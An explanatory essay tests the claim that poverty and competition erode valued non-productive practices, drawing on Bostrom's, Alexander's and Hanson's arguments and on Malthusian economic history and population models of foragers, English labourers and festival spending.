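# Culture and Leisure in Subsistence Societies as Evidence about Value Erosion

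## Why would poverty and competition erode values, and how can history test it?

Value erosion is the loss, through poverty or competition, of things that people care about for their own sake. Several writers on the far future take the danger seriously. They argue that music, play, worship and idle company use up time and goods, so where everyone is poor and rivals are close by, people who put those resources into work and children instead will do better. If the pressure lasts long enough, they conclude, only what helps production or reproduction will remain.

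These writers are concerned with the future, but the two conditions they worry about, low incomes and hard competition, also describe most of the past. Nearly everyone who lived before about 1800 was poor by the standards of today's rich countries, and most societies had neighbours who could raid, absorb or outgrow them. Foragers, who live by hunting, fishing and gathering, and the peasant farmers who largely replaced them have lived under these conditions for thousands of years, so what they did with their spare time and food can help test whether the reasoning holds. The relevant evidence is their non-productive practices, meaning activities that use time or goods without any obvious gain in output, survival or number of children. This definition allows for hidden gains, since a lavish feast may work as a costly signal, a display that others believe because it takes too many resources to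 fake.

### The erosion claim

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes a scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun". He suggests that much of what gives human life its meaning is the enjoyment, for their own sake, of things like humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, friendship and sport. People have a taste for these because it was adaptive in the past, meaning that those who had it left more descendants. Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that it will stay adaptive. The fittest way of life in some future economy might be ceaseless drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The workers may well be conscious, but Bostrom still considers their world badly impoverished because it contains so little of what gives life value.

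Bostrom calls those who hold out in such a world eudaemonic agents, after the Greek word for a flourishing life. They stay conscious and keep their hobbies, and competitors who have given up one or the other outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents might then run out of resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks. Bostrom considers a shrinking share a disaster too, because resources that could have supported flourishing lives go to agents who don't live such lives. He describes this scenario to weaken the assumption that evolution leads somewhere good if nobody interferes, and doesn't forecast that it will happen.

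Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, made a similar point with a fable in 2014. A few rats land on an island full of food. They lounge, eat and compose works of art, and each has a dozen children who each have a dozen more, until there are ten thousand rats, the most the island can feed. From then on, some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging for food, and its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats. After a while no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it disappears within a few generations. The same happens to rats who limit their families or ration the island's nuts.

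Alexander argues that art flourishes today largely because of temporary plenty. He compares modern people to deep-sea creatures that have found a whale carcass and can gorge until other animals arrive and multiply. If plenty is what permits art, people who lived before it should have had very little art. But Alexander also names other limits on the erosion of values, including those of the body (an exhausted slave works badly) and people's ability to agree on rules and enforce them, and he grants that real evolution is less Malthusian than the island. Evidence of art among the poor would therefore count heavily against the island as a picture of human history, but less against his wider argument.

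*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post replying to Alexander, objects that he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour. Moloch is his name for competition that destroys what the competitors value. The post argues that niceness can win if the assumption is relaxed from 100 per cent selfishness to 95 per cent. That may be right about people who could cooperate but don't. It does little to answer the rat example, because the rats needn't be selfish at all. The scrounging sect could be gentle, generous and devoted to its young, and still raise more young than the other rats.

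### Why copied minds would be poor

An emulation, or em, is a hypothetical computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks and works as the original did. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy full of ems, in which wages are very low. If an em programmer earns more than it costs to run her computer, somebody can profit by making another copy of her, who has the same skills and wants the same kind of job. Copying pushes the wage down until it barely covers the hardware. Human populations also grow in response to high wages, but slowly, because a couple can have about one child a year, as Bostrom points out, and the child takes about 15 years to mature. Factories, by contrast, would produce ems as fast as they could, as Hanson explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. Economic growth would not keep wages up, because average income rises only while output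 grows faster than population, and a population of ems could double within days. Hanson estimates that if copies of a thousand different people competed for jobs, and a thousand useful tweaks to those copies were available, almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

Hanson thinks this fate extends beyond ems. In his essay *This is the Dream Time* he observes that if income doubled only once a century, a million years would multiply it by 10<sup>3000</sup>, while the galaxy will have perhaps 10<sup>70</sup> atoms available, so growth has to slow down. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, already have far more children than their neighbours, and unless strong central controls prevent it, such groups will eventually outgrow the economy and bring income per head back to subsistence. The result is a Malthusian equilibrium, in which population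 has grown as far as it can. Subsistence income here means the income at which births equal deaths, as Gregory Clark defines it in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, and it can lie well above starvation.

Poverty of this kind allows more pleasure than the word suggests. Hanson's ems work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience, but they need not go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Values can also erode without making anyone miserable, because erosion concerns what a life has lost, however the person living it feels. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether an emulation that worked constantly would suffer or enjoy itself, and he warns readers against answering by imagining themselves in its place. Such a worker could enjoy every minute and still have no music or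 friends.

### The historical reply

Hanson tells readers who find wages near subsistence frightening that they are nothing new. He says that almost every animal that ever lived, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence, as a billion people still do: "Historically, it is by far the usual case." The economist Bryan Caplan quoted this passage in a hostile review on Econlib in 2016. He argued that middle-class American parents would feel worse if they were told that their child would earn a subsistence wage, just like nearly everyone in history.

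Caplan is right about the comfort, but Hanson's remark is more interesting as evidence than as consolation. If almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, then most of the people who ever sang, played games, prayed or fell in love did so near subsistence, so a low income alone cannot be enough to reduce life to work and breeding. Bostrom concedes a version of this point. He rejects the explanation that people dance, joke, write poetry and throw parties because modern conditions have moved human behaviour far from what would maximise the number of descendants, since "even our Pleistocene ancestors exhibited many of these 'useless' behaviors". Those ancestors were ice-age foragers, as the Pleistocene ended nearly twelve thousand years ago.

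In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argues that people near subsistence believed many false things but mostly behaved adaptively, whereas modern wealth cushions people who act on values that aren't adaptive. If so, these ancestors had art because it benefited them, and whatever rich societies have added since is at risk, which should make an optimist hesitate. Hanson also says that they gave themselves over to art only rarely, for instance around a campfire with stories or dances, whereas people now can hear music all day. That is a claim about how often they did so, so evidence that ancient people had some art doesn't settle whether it is true.

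Selection also limits the reply. Caplan argues that the people chosen for copying would be the most robot-like ones, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. No peasant village could choose its members that way. Differences like this limit what we can learn about ems from the past, but they don't make the past a worse test of the general claim that poverty and competition strip values away.

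### Three routes to erosion

That general claim runs together at least three processes, and each would leave different traces.

Deprivation is the simplest of these mechanisms. People too poor to keep up a practice drop it, as when a family eats the pig it was fattening for a feast. This can happen within a week and doesn't depend on some people having more children than others. If deprivation is the main cause of value erosion, non-productive practices should rise and fall with income. They should shrink in famine years, shrink more among landless labourers than among neighbours with land, and return after a couple of good harvests. Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* suggests a similar pattern for a different reason. It proposes that humans evolved to spend more on leisure, charity and morals in good times because allies and reputation are the main investments that last until the next bad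 time. Deprivation should also have more effect on practices that need many resources than on those that need few, so hunger can end feasting long before it ends singing.

Alexander's rats are an example of selection within a population. Those who devote fewer resources to a practice leave more descendants or imitators, so the practice becomes rarer even if no one decides to give it up. Poverty alone is not enough for this to happen. Families must also differ in how much they devote to the practice, children must take after their parents (or imitators after their models), and the resources saved must lead to more surviving children or followers. But the process can start with only a few people, and Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people alive now would forgo leisure if that let them multiply.

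Suppose one family in a hundred skips the festivals, their children do the same, and skipping brings 1 per cent more surviving children per generation. The ratio of skippers to celebrants starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 1 per cent each generation. Reaching 99 to 1 requires a 9,801-fold increase, which takes about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at twenty-five years per generation. With a 5 per cent advantage, it takes under 5,000 years.

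Selection should therefore produce a long decline in one direction, even at constant income, with no recovery after a good harvest. At any given date, the families who celebrate least should have the most surviving children. The populations that have lived longest at the limit of their food supply should have the least art of all. But humans were foragers for far longer than 23,000 years, so if foragers at the end of that time still danced, at least one assumption behind the prediction must be wrong. Dancing may have reduced the number of their surviving children by much less than 1 per cent, or its benefits may have made up for the loss. Children may not have reliably taken after their parents in how much they danced. Or forager populations may have spent too little time at the limit of their food supply for the resources saved by dancing less to matter.

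When whole societies compete, those that devote fewer resources to a practice conquer or absorb the others, or the others copy them to keep up. Bostrom explains why a society cannot easily opt out. If one power protects its eudaemonic citizens at the expense of output, selection reappears at a higher level, between that power and rivals that care only about output. He adds that a power that foresees this may cut back on its pleasures preemptively. Alexander's historical example is farming, which he says spread even though it may have been a worse life than foraging.

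If competition between groups erodes values, the losses should be abrupt and cluster around conquests and dangerous frontiers. Remote islands should keep customs that take a lot of time or resources and that crowded regions have lost. Most importantly, the winners should on average have been more austere than the losers. This last prediction is the easiest to take for granted. The spread of farming shows that one way of life can displace another, but not that farmers danced less than the foragers they displaced, or that this was why they won.

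Timing often helps distinguish these processes. For example, deprivation would explain why a village cancels its feast after a failed harvest and revives it three years later, but the other two processes would not explain it well.

### Survival, share and content

A historical test could measure whether a practice survived at all, what share of people's time and goods it took, or whether its content changed. Alexander's fable, in which art vanishes from the island, is about survival. Bostrom's claim is broader, since he worries that valuable activities will "become rarer or disappear altogether".

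Survival is the easiest of these to establish but the least informative. Imagine a village that keeps sixty feast days a year and spends a tenth of its grain on them, with songs and plays that the villagers make up for fun. Two hundred years later, only one feast day is left. Each household brings a loaf, and the landlord's steward reads out the rents in place of the songs and plays. A historian who asks only whether the village had a festival will answer yes for both dates, although the villagers have lost 59 of their 60 feast days and everything they used to enjoy about them.

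The survival of a practice refutes the extreme claim that erosion leaves nothing, but it settles little else. A bone flute shows that somebody made a flute, but not how many people heard it or how often. Its owner also may not have been poor. Court poetry and great temples come from societies with low average incomes, but their patrons were rich, so the relevant measure is the share of income an ordinary household spent on culture.

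Shares can also mislead. Time and goods can move in opposite directions. A labourer with no work in winter, for example, has plenty of free hours but nothing to eat. A small share also doesn't prove erosion without a comparison, such as the same people in an earlier century or similar people under less pressure.

Content is the hardest to judge. Bostrom finds it plausible that humour, music and poetry improve a life apart from their social uses, but he is much more doubtful about the pursuit of fashion or military bravado. A society could keep its total spending steady while shifting it from songs to parades. Hanson expects large changes of this general kind. He holds that foragers became farmers only under strong cultural pressure, that people feel this pressure less as they get rich, and that poor descendants would move back towards the farmers' culture. Such a change could transform what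 people valued without reducing the hours they gave to ritual. Whether it counts as erosion depends on whether the people who lost the old content had cared about it for its own sake, which is much harder to find out than how many days they feasted.

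## Were foragers and farmers really living near subsistence?

We can use the past to test the erosion claim only if people then really were poor and under pressure. Hanson takes their poverty for granted. The usual argument that they were poor goes back to Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798.

### How the Malthusian model works

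In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark builds the Malthusian model from three assumptions. The birth rate rises with living standards, although custom also affects it. The death rate falls as living standards rise. Living standards fall as the population grows.

The last assumption holds because land is limited. Clark imagines a peasant with fifty acres. Working alone, he does best to keep cattle or sheep that fend for themselves. With a second worker he can also keep milk cows. With several more he can plough the land for grain, and with many more he can turn it into a garden, manuring and hoeing by hand. Each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so output per head falls.

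Given these assumptions, births equal deaths at only one income, the subsistence income, so birth and death rates determine how well people live in the long run. A run of good harvests lifts people above this income for a while. Births then exceed deaths, the population grows, and food per head falls until growth stops. A plague kills people but leaves the land intact, so the survivors have more each, and the population grows until the gain is gone. Better technology also raises income only temporarily. A new plough lets the same land feed more people, and after some generations there are more people living at the old income.

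Clark's main evidence for this balance is how slowly populations grew. A woman can bear twelve or more children, but he calculates that before 1800 the average woman had only 2.005 who survived to adulthood.

The economic historian Brad DeLong argues in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"* that families with anything to spare were under great pressure to use it to raise more children, because they needed a surviving son. In poor patriarchal societies, he argues, reaching late middle age without one came close to social death, and when population grew slowly about a third of people faced this prospect.

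### Why subsistence need not mean hunger

An invented example shows how subsistence income can rise. Suppose a society has 30 + 5*y* births and 50 − 5*y* deaths a year per thousand people, where *y* is income per head. Births and deaths are equal, at 40 per thousand, when *y* is 2. In a stable population, life expectancy at birth is one divided by the death rate, which here gives 25 years.

If a new disease causes five more deaths per thousand at every level of income, deaths exceed births, the population shrinks, and income per head rises until births and deaths are equal again, at a *y* of 2.5. People are a quarter richer, but their life expectancy has dropped to about 23.5 years. Constant violence would have the same effect. If couples instead marry later, and births fall by five per thousand at every level of income, *y* also settles at 2.5, but life expectancy rises to nearly 27 years.

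Subsistence income, the income at which a population stays stable, can vary widely between societies. Clark writes that an income at which one society subsisted would have led others to die out. England's population was stable around both 1400 and 1650, but he finds that a farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650. Two pounds a day would have kept a man alive and fit for work.

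Bryan Caplan, who attacked Hanson's reassurance about low wages, has also disputed Clark's claim that misfortune made people richer. Clark answered in *Clark Replies* that incomes would end up higher even if a cause of death also reduced output. In *Reply to Clark*, Caplan accepts that plague may simply have killed people, but objects that harvest failures cut output and chronic illness drained the economy. Clark's point follows from the model as long as people die more often at a given income. A harvest failure that kills only by making people poor doesn't meet this condition and leaves the survivors no richer in the long run, so Caplan is right about bad harvests even if Clark is right about plague.

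### What the income figures are worth

The economist Angus Maddison compiled the best-known estimates of income in the distant past. Clark reports that they show income per head, in 1990 dollars, rising from $450 in the year 1 to $1,232 in 1820 in western Europe, and from $400 to $669 in Japan. He distrusts these figures because he thinks they rest on an assumption that better technology must have made people richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, consider the opposite possibility, that Maddison filled gaps in the record by assuming stagnation, though they add that he denied it. Because the estimates may rest on either assumption, they can't settle how poor people were.

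English records are much better. In *English Economic Growth*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues estimated England's output for each year from 1270 and found that income per head grew by 0.20 per cent a year until 1700. Most of the growth came in bursts, during the Black Death crisis of the fourteenth century and after 1650. At that rate income more than doubles over the period, and Broadberry and colleagues infer from later incomes that late medieval people must have lived "well above 'bare bones subsistence'". The late medieval diet wasn't especially high in calories, but animals supplied a large part of English farm output.

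This rise can be consistent with Clark's finding that wages halved between 1400 and 1650, because the two series measure different things. Income per head includes landlords' rents and merchants' profits, and it goes up when people work more days. Clark measures what a labourer could buy with one day's pay. His series is more useful for judging what ordinary people could afford, although it leaves out whatever a family grew or made for itself.

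Income estimates for foragers are far shakier. In 2015 the historian Ian Morris put the income of a Palaeolithic forager at $1.10 a day in 1990 dollars. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow presume that he priced the forager's food. They object that such a figure leaves out other things foragers got for free that people now pay for, including medicine, care in old age, music, storytelling, religious services and camping at the best sites in the Dordogne. They admit that pricing these things is a bit silly.

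If an estimate of living standards counts food but not songs, a people who sing every night will look exactly as poor as a people who eat the same but never sing. Researchers studying value erosion therefore can't use such an estimate to tell whether poverty leaves room for culture. But this omission doesn't show that foragers ate well, and bodies are better evidence of how they ate than prices are.

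### Heights and early deaths

Children who go hungry or are often ill grow up shorter. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Karnofsky collected average heights for modern forager societies. The average was under 5 feet 3 inches for men in six of the seven societies with figures for men, and under 5 feet for women in six of the seven with figures for women. American men average 5 feet 9 inches. Judging from their skeletons, people before farming were probably somewhat taller than recent foragers but still short by today's standards, and Karnofsky concludes that they were probably worse fed as young children. Farming seems to have made things worse. In *WEEK 2*, a page for his 2026 course on economic history, DeLong writes that people who gave up foraging for wheat, rice and maize became shorter, sicker and more unequal.

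Karnofsky averages the available figures for modern foragers and finds that about 20 per cent of children died before their first birthday and 35 per cent before they were fifteen. In rich countries today, fewer than 1 per cent die before fifteen. Adult foragers also died earlier than adults do now, at rates similar to those in Sweden in the 1750s.

These figures show that life was hard, but they don't measure how much people had to spare. In Clark's model, high mortality from disease helps keep income per head high. A couple who have lost two of their five children may still have plenty to eat. Height is a better sign of hunger, although childhood infections can stunt people who have enough food.

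### Two tests of the model

Ashraf and Galor tested the model by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If Malthus was right, places with better soil or technology should have had more people per square kilometre, but those people should have been no richer. They used the number of years since the people of each territory took up farming as a proxy for technology, because societies that farmed earlier tended to have more advanced transport, communication and crafts later.

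The results fit the prediction. Among the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, a 1 per cent longer history of farming was associated with 1.34 per cent more people per square kilometre but only 0.16 per cent more income. A country that had farmed for twice as long as another would have been about two and a half times as densely populated but only 12 per cent richer. Land that was 1 per cent more productive was associated with 0.58 per cent more people and 0.04 per cent more income. Ashraf and Galor could not distinguish either income effect from zero.

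That doesn't show that the effects were zero. With so few countries, the margin of error on the farming result reaches about 0.4, which would make a country with twice the history of farming about a third richer. The income figures also come from Maddison. To check that early farming caused dense settlement, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild species people could domesticate in each region, and the effect on population became stronger. They had too few countries to run the same check on income. Even a perfect result wouldn't show how well people lived, since countries could have equal incomes and all be comfortable.

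In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) compared the real wages of unskilled English builders with the size of the population in each decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. As the model predicts, wages rose steeply when repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, then fell as the population recovered. By 1630, wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300. The economists conclude that productivity did not grow at all before 1600.

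But the return was extremely slow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population would have taken 116 years to recover half its losses if the number of days people worked changed as recent research suggests, and 354 years if it stayed constant. Two earlier studies estimated 107 and 431 years. The estimate that assumes constant working days is so uncertain that it is compatible with no response to income at all. English families seem to have felt little of the pressure DeLong describes, or to have spent much of their extra income on something other than more children.

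A weak response also allows long periods of prosperity. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, the wage that a society tends towards is

*w* = *µ* / (*αγ*) + a constant,

where *w* is the logarithm of the wage, *µ* is the growth of productivity per decade, *α* is the importance of land in production and *γ* is the response of population growth to income. When *γ* is small, even slow progress keeps wages well above the level they would reach without it. With the English values, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade eventually doubles the wage, and 6 per cent quadruples it. The economists think this could explain the golden ages of ancient Greece, Rome, Song China and Holland, some of which lasted for centuries.

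### Why were there so few foragers?

Foragers left no wage records, so the evidence on how close they lived to subsistence comes from births and deaths. Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history*, found that five hunter-gatherer populations studied in the twentieth century grew by an average of 1.1 per cent a year. Foragers cannot have sustained that rate over the long run. At 1 per cent a year, a band of 100 people would reach the world's present population in less than two thousand years, yet after well over a hundred thousand years of foraging there were perhaps four to ten million people.

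Gurven and Davison used the birth and death rates of these five populations and five other small-scale societies to work out what could have reduced population growth to zero. Higher mortality alone would have had to cut life expectancy to about 22 years on average, and in the fastest-growing societies to below 20, lower than any observed in a human population. Lower fertility alone would have required fewer than four births per woman in most of the societies, which is rare without contraception or widespread sterility. Ordinary variation between good and bad years would have had to be at least twelve times as large as the differences they observed between societies.

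Epidemics, wars and famines could have kept forager populations from growing, but they would have had to come very often. For the average hunter-gatherer population, a disaster that multiplied child deaths by five and adult deaths by twenty would have had to strike every 21 years. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Ache of Paraguay have no memory or record of anything like that over roughly a century. Gurven and Davison therefore favour a combination of causes. If women had five children each instead of about six, and mortality was 20 per cent higher than in the populations they studied, an equally severe disaster every 120 years would have been enough.

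Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, put more weight on food, arguing that forager populations repeatedly grew fast and crashed around a limit set by the environment's productivity. Archaeologists who estimate population from radiocarbon dates find growth of only about 0.04 per cent a year in prehistoric Australia, but Tallavaara and Jørgensen use simulated data to show that this method smooths out booms and crashes that last a few decades. Tax records show such swings among the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland, who still lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering in the sixteenth century. Their numbers grew by 1 to 3 per cent a year in good periods. In northern Finland, the Sámi population collapsed between 1645 and 1655, after a period of rapid growth, while people complained of hunger and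 a shortage of game. An earlier crash there, between 1577 and 1590, followed raids in a war between Russia and Sweden.

If disease and war held numbers down, most generations of foragers would have lived well below the limit of their food supply, whereas if food did, people would have gone hungry whenever the population peaked. Gurven and Davison's calculations don't show which explanation is right, because they don't model food and their catastrophes could include famines. On both accounts, forager numbers sometimes grew quickly, and in Clark's terms a growing population has an income above subsistence. It is less clear how much of the time this was so. Gurven and Davison suggest a saw-toothed pattern, with more time spent growing than shrinking, which would put incomes above subsistence in most years. Tallavaara and Jørgensen describe short bursts of rapid growth followed by rapid decline,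 which doesn't imply that populations spent more time growing than shrinking.

### How long is the long run?

Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient Rome, thinks that people apply Malthus far too loosely. When he writes that the Roman Empire improved life for ordinary people, some readers reply that the improvement can't have mattered, because a better-run society would soon have had more people who were just as miserable. He answers them in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on his blog ACOUP.

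Devereaux accepts that the conclusion follows if the premises are true and enough time passes, but argues that there was never enough time. Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, and the world's population grew without stalling from the beginning of agriculture. New crops and methods, trade, mills, draught animals or a less greedy government could all create what he calls "headroom". Premodern populations grew so slowly that the headroom could last for centuries, until an invasion, a plague or another invention changed the situation.

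Devereaux also points out that two societies with the same amount of food can have very different living standards. A family eating 3,000 calories a head may live in a mud hut with no pottery, or under a tiled roof with good dishes and clean water from an aqueduct. Late medieval peasants often seem to have owned more than their Roman or early medieval predecessors, even where wages measured in grain had not risen. He grants that falling wages before the Black Death and rising wages after it largely fit what Malthus would have expected.

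His argument from continuous population growth is weaker than the rest. In Clark's model, population keeps growing as technology improves while income stays close to subsistence, so growth doesn't show that people had much to spare. Gurven and Davison's figures put world population growth at only about 0.07 per cent a year between 7,000 and 500 years ago, which is about what slow technical progress would produce. The argument about timing is much stronger, and the English estimates support it.

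DeLong defended the model against a similar critic, Rafael Guthmann, in a 2023 post titled *Yes: Pre-Modern Economies Were Meaningfully "Malthusian"*. Guthmann argued that living standards in the West rose and fell in waves lasting centuries, which he took as proof that Malthusians were wrong. DeLong replied with a simulation in which technology improves by 5 per cent a century, population responds to income, and random shocks represent plagues and good harvests. In his first run, which followed Malthus's rules throughout, living standards rose for 500 years, crashed, and then hardly changed for another 400. DeLong adds that a taste for luxuries, late marriage or a long imperial peace can also raise incomes within such an economy, and that its long-run tendencies can take 500 years to appear.

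His defence is even safer than it looks. In the simulation, the population grows by 1 per cent a year when incomes are 40 per cent above subsistence, which is at least three times the response that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England. If centuries of prosperity can occur under such a strong pull back to subsistence, they should occur more easily under a weak one. But with this defence DeLong also concedes most of Devereaux's argument, because a theory that allows 500 good years can't be used to dismiss evidence that Romans lived well under a particular emperor. By 2025, in *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, he was describing the Malthusian treadmill as real for necessities but not for luxuries or culture.

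### How much people had to spare

The amount of slack depended heavily on when and where people lived. Foragers probably had the most slack while their numbers were recovering from a crash, and the least when game ran short at the end of a boom. Farmers who settled empty land could also live well for a long time. Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014), in *The Invisible Cliff*, modelled such a settlement and found an early period of surplus, when food was plentiful enough not to affect births or deaths. Abundant land and high yields prolonged this period, while having many children shortened it. Chronic shortage then set in quickly, so the last generation with plenty might have had little warning.

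In long-settled England, the best time for labourers was the century after the Black Death. Bouscasse and colleagues report that real daily wages rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440, but that income rose by only 70 per cent after allowing for changes in days worked. This suggests that labourers took much of the gain as time off, though historians still disagree about how much the working year changed.

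Clark's wheat wages give a rough idea of what this meant for a household. Suppose that a labourer worked 250 days a year and that his family ate as much as three working men, or six pounds of wheat a day. In 1400 his pay, spread over the whole year, would have bought about twelve pounds of wheat a day, leaving half for ale, meat, clothes, candles and feasts. In 1650 it would have bought about six pounds, all of which the family would have needed for bread. Everything else would have had to come from what his wife and children could earn or grow.

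## Can art and leisure last in a population held at subsistence?

In a Malthusian economy, population growth erodes a margin like the English labourer's in 1400 only if people spend it on things that lead to births or prevent deaths. A society that spends it on music and holidays can keep doing so indefinitely, with a smaller population. It is much harder to say whether this spending would last if some of the neighbours preferred to have more children.

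### A taste that everyone shares

Suppose that output per head is

*y* = *A h*<sup>1−*a*</sup> (*T*/*N*)<sup>*a*</sup>

where *A* is the level of technology, *h* the hours each person works, *T* the amount of land and *N* the number of people. The land share, *a*, measures how strongly output depends on land. With *a* at 0.5, doubling the number of people on the same land lowers output per head by 29 per cent.

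The population stops changing once *y* has reached subsistence income. Call that income *s*, put it in place of *y*, and solve for the number of people:

*N* = *T* (*A*/*s*)<sup>1/*a*</sup> *h*<sup>(1−*a*)/*a*</sup>

When *a* is 0.5, the exponent on *h* is 1, so population is proportional to hours worked. If everyone works 10 per cent less, the population ends up 10 per cent smaller. Each person consumes as much as before, because having 11 per cent more land makes up for the shorter hours. The calculation assumes that rest has no effect on births or deaths. But people who dig less also need less food, so the population would probably fall by less than 10 per cent.

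Now suppose that people work as long as they used to but give a tenth of their output to festivals that affect neither births nor deaths. Only the other nine-tenths supports the population, which therefore settles where 0.9*y* equals *s*. Total income per head is then about 11 per cent higher than before. Since *N* is proportional to 1/*y*<sup>2</sup>, the population is 19 per cent smaller. Everyone has as much bread as their ancestors had, and festivals as well. Even if people gave half their output to festivals, the population would not die out but would settle at a quarter of its former size.

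This leaves the first generations with less bread until the population has shrunk. But they might hardly notice the shrinking. If population responded to income as weakly as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England, it would fall at first by only 0.5 to 0.9 per cent a decade.

How far the population finally falls depends heavily on the land share, *a*. If *a* is one-third, a given fall in population does less to relieve the pressure on land, so the population falls further, by 19 per cent in the leisure example and 27 per cent in the festival example.

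It also depends on what a festival consists of. *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* counts religious ceremonies, barbers and servants as part of material living standards, along with food. If births and deaths depended on this total, money spent on a procession would support as many children as the same money spent on grain. The festival example assumes that it supports none. Most real festivals must fall somewhere in between, because they include food. If half of the festival spending nourished people as well as ordinary meals do, the population would end up about 10 per cent smaller, not 19.

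### A taste that only some share

If every family keeps the festivals, the population is smaller but holds steady at an income 11 per cent above *s*. If half of the families on the same land drop the festivals and spend that tenth of their output on raising children, their numbers still grow at that income. The land becomes more crowded and income falls towards *s*, which leaves the celebrating families with 10 per cent less bread than they need to replace themselves, so they can die out.

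It can take a very long time, though. If the two groups start equal in number and the thrifty families grow 0.1 per cent a year faster, they will outnumber the celebrating families 99 to 1 after ln(99)/0.001, or about 4,600 years. The celebrating families will then be one in a hundred of the population. With a difference of 1 per cent a year, this takes about 460 years.

The English estimates suggest that the slower figure is closer to the truth. Families that skip the festivals have 11 per cent more to spend on everything else. If population growth responds to income as Bouscasse and colleagues found, these families would grow only 0.05 to 0.09 per cent a year faster. The celebrating families would then take 5,000 to 10,000 years to fall to one in a hundred, which is comparable to the history of farming in Britain. With the stronger response that DeLong assumed in his simulation, the gap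 would be roughly 0.3 per cent a year and the decline would take about 1,500 years. A thrifty family among spendthrift neighbours may gain more than a whole country does from a rise in wages, and neither figure measures that gain.

These times also depend on children taking after their parents, an assumption economists sometimes build into their models. Collins's *Economic growth and evolution* describes a model by Oded Galor and Omer Moav in which people genetically inherit a preference either for many children or for fewer, better educated ones. A taste for festivals could also run in families, through genes or upbringing, but people pick up such tastes from friends, priests and spouses too.

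The savings must also go into raising children. If a thrifty family buys a better roof instead, or its landlord notices that it has grain to spare and raises the rent, the family won't outgrow its neighbours by as much.

The thrifty can slowly displace the festival-goers only if people don't change sides, which may be the least realistic condition of all. Suppose the thrifty have an advantage of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 2.5 per cent over a 25-year generation. If one thrifty child in forty grows up to join the festival-goers, and nobody goes the other way, the thrifty gain nothing. If one in eighty does, the two groups settle at equal numbers. A much larger advantage can withstand more defection: at 1 per cent a year, the thrifty could lose about one child in five before they stopped gaining. Slow displacement therefore requires parents to pass on their tastes to their children with great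 accuracy over a great many generations. People might also switch in the other direction if they saw thrifty families doing well, and festivals would then vanish much faster than birth rates alone could remove them.

### Bread and circuses

*Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018) bases a theory of economic growth on the difference between goods that keep people alive and goods that people only enjoy. An abstract of the 2014 version, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014), describes the second kind, circuses, as pure entertainment with no effect on survival. Food per head stays near subsistence because the population grows whenever food becomes more plentiful. But if people get better at putting on circuses, everyone can have more of them, and population growth does not cancel the gain.

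Living standards can therefore rise for as long as technology improves, even though the Malthusian limit on food still holds. Dutta and colleagues argue that newer income estimates fit this better than the old picture of stagnation, because the estimates vary much more between times and places. In the 2014 abstract they also argued that people believe growth was flat before the Industrial Revolution largely because historians measured food production.

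The result in *Entertaining Malthus* depends on circuses having no effect on births or deaths. This is an extreme assumption, but some evidence suggests that many goods came close to meeting it. *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (2015), an earlier paper by co-author Lemin Wu, compared English birth and death rates in the three centuries before 1800 with how much of particular goods a wage could buy. It reports that population growth barely changed when pasture goods such as beef became more affordable. Barley and oats, the staples of the poor, accounted for almost the whole effect of wages on births and deaths, although they made up only about a tenth of the economy.

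Wheat mattered surprisingly little, and a weak statistical relationship can hide a real effect. But the finding makes sense if births and deaths responded most to income among people who lived on porridge. It implies that much of English output, including candles and cotton, could have grown without adding many people.

Even if circuses kill nobody, a family that skips them can still buy more barley and raise more children than one that pays to attend. *Entertaining Malthus* therefore supports the derivation above, in which a shared taste can last, but gives no reason to expect that everyone will keep sharing it.

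### Why luxuries stayed scarce

Wu accepts what Dutta and colleagues dispute, that average living standards showed no lasting upward trend before the Industrial Revolution, and finds this very puzzling. In *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* the two kinds of goods are bread and flowers, and the difference between them is one of degree. A good is more of a luxury the more it adds to people's satisfaction compared with what it adds to population growth. Beef is a luxury next to potatoes but a necessity next to diamonds. The Malthusian mechanism fixes only the amount of bread per head, so in the long run living standards grow at the rate

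*β*(*g*<sub>F</sub> − *g*<sub>B</sub>)

where *β* is the share of their resources that people devote to flowers, *g*<sub>F</sub> is the growth of productivity in flowers and *g*<sub>B</sub> is its growth in bread. If people devote half of their resources to flowers, and productivity grows by 1 per cent a decade in flowers and 0.5 per cent in bread, living standards double in less than 3,000 years.

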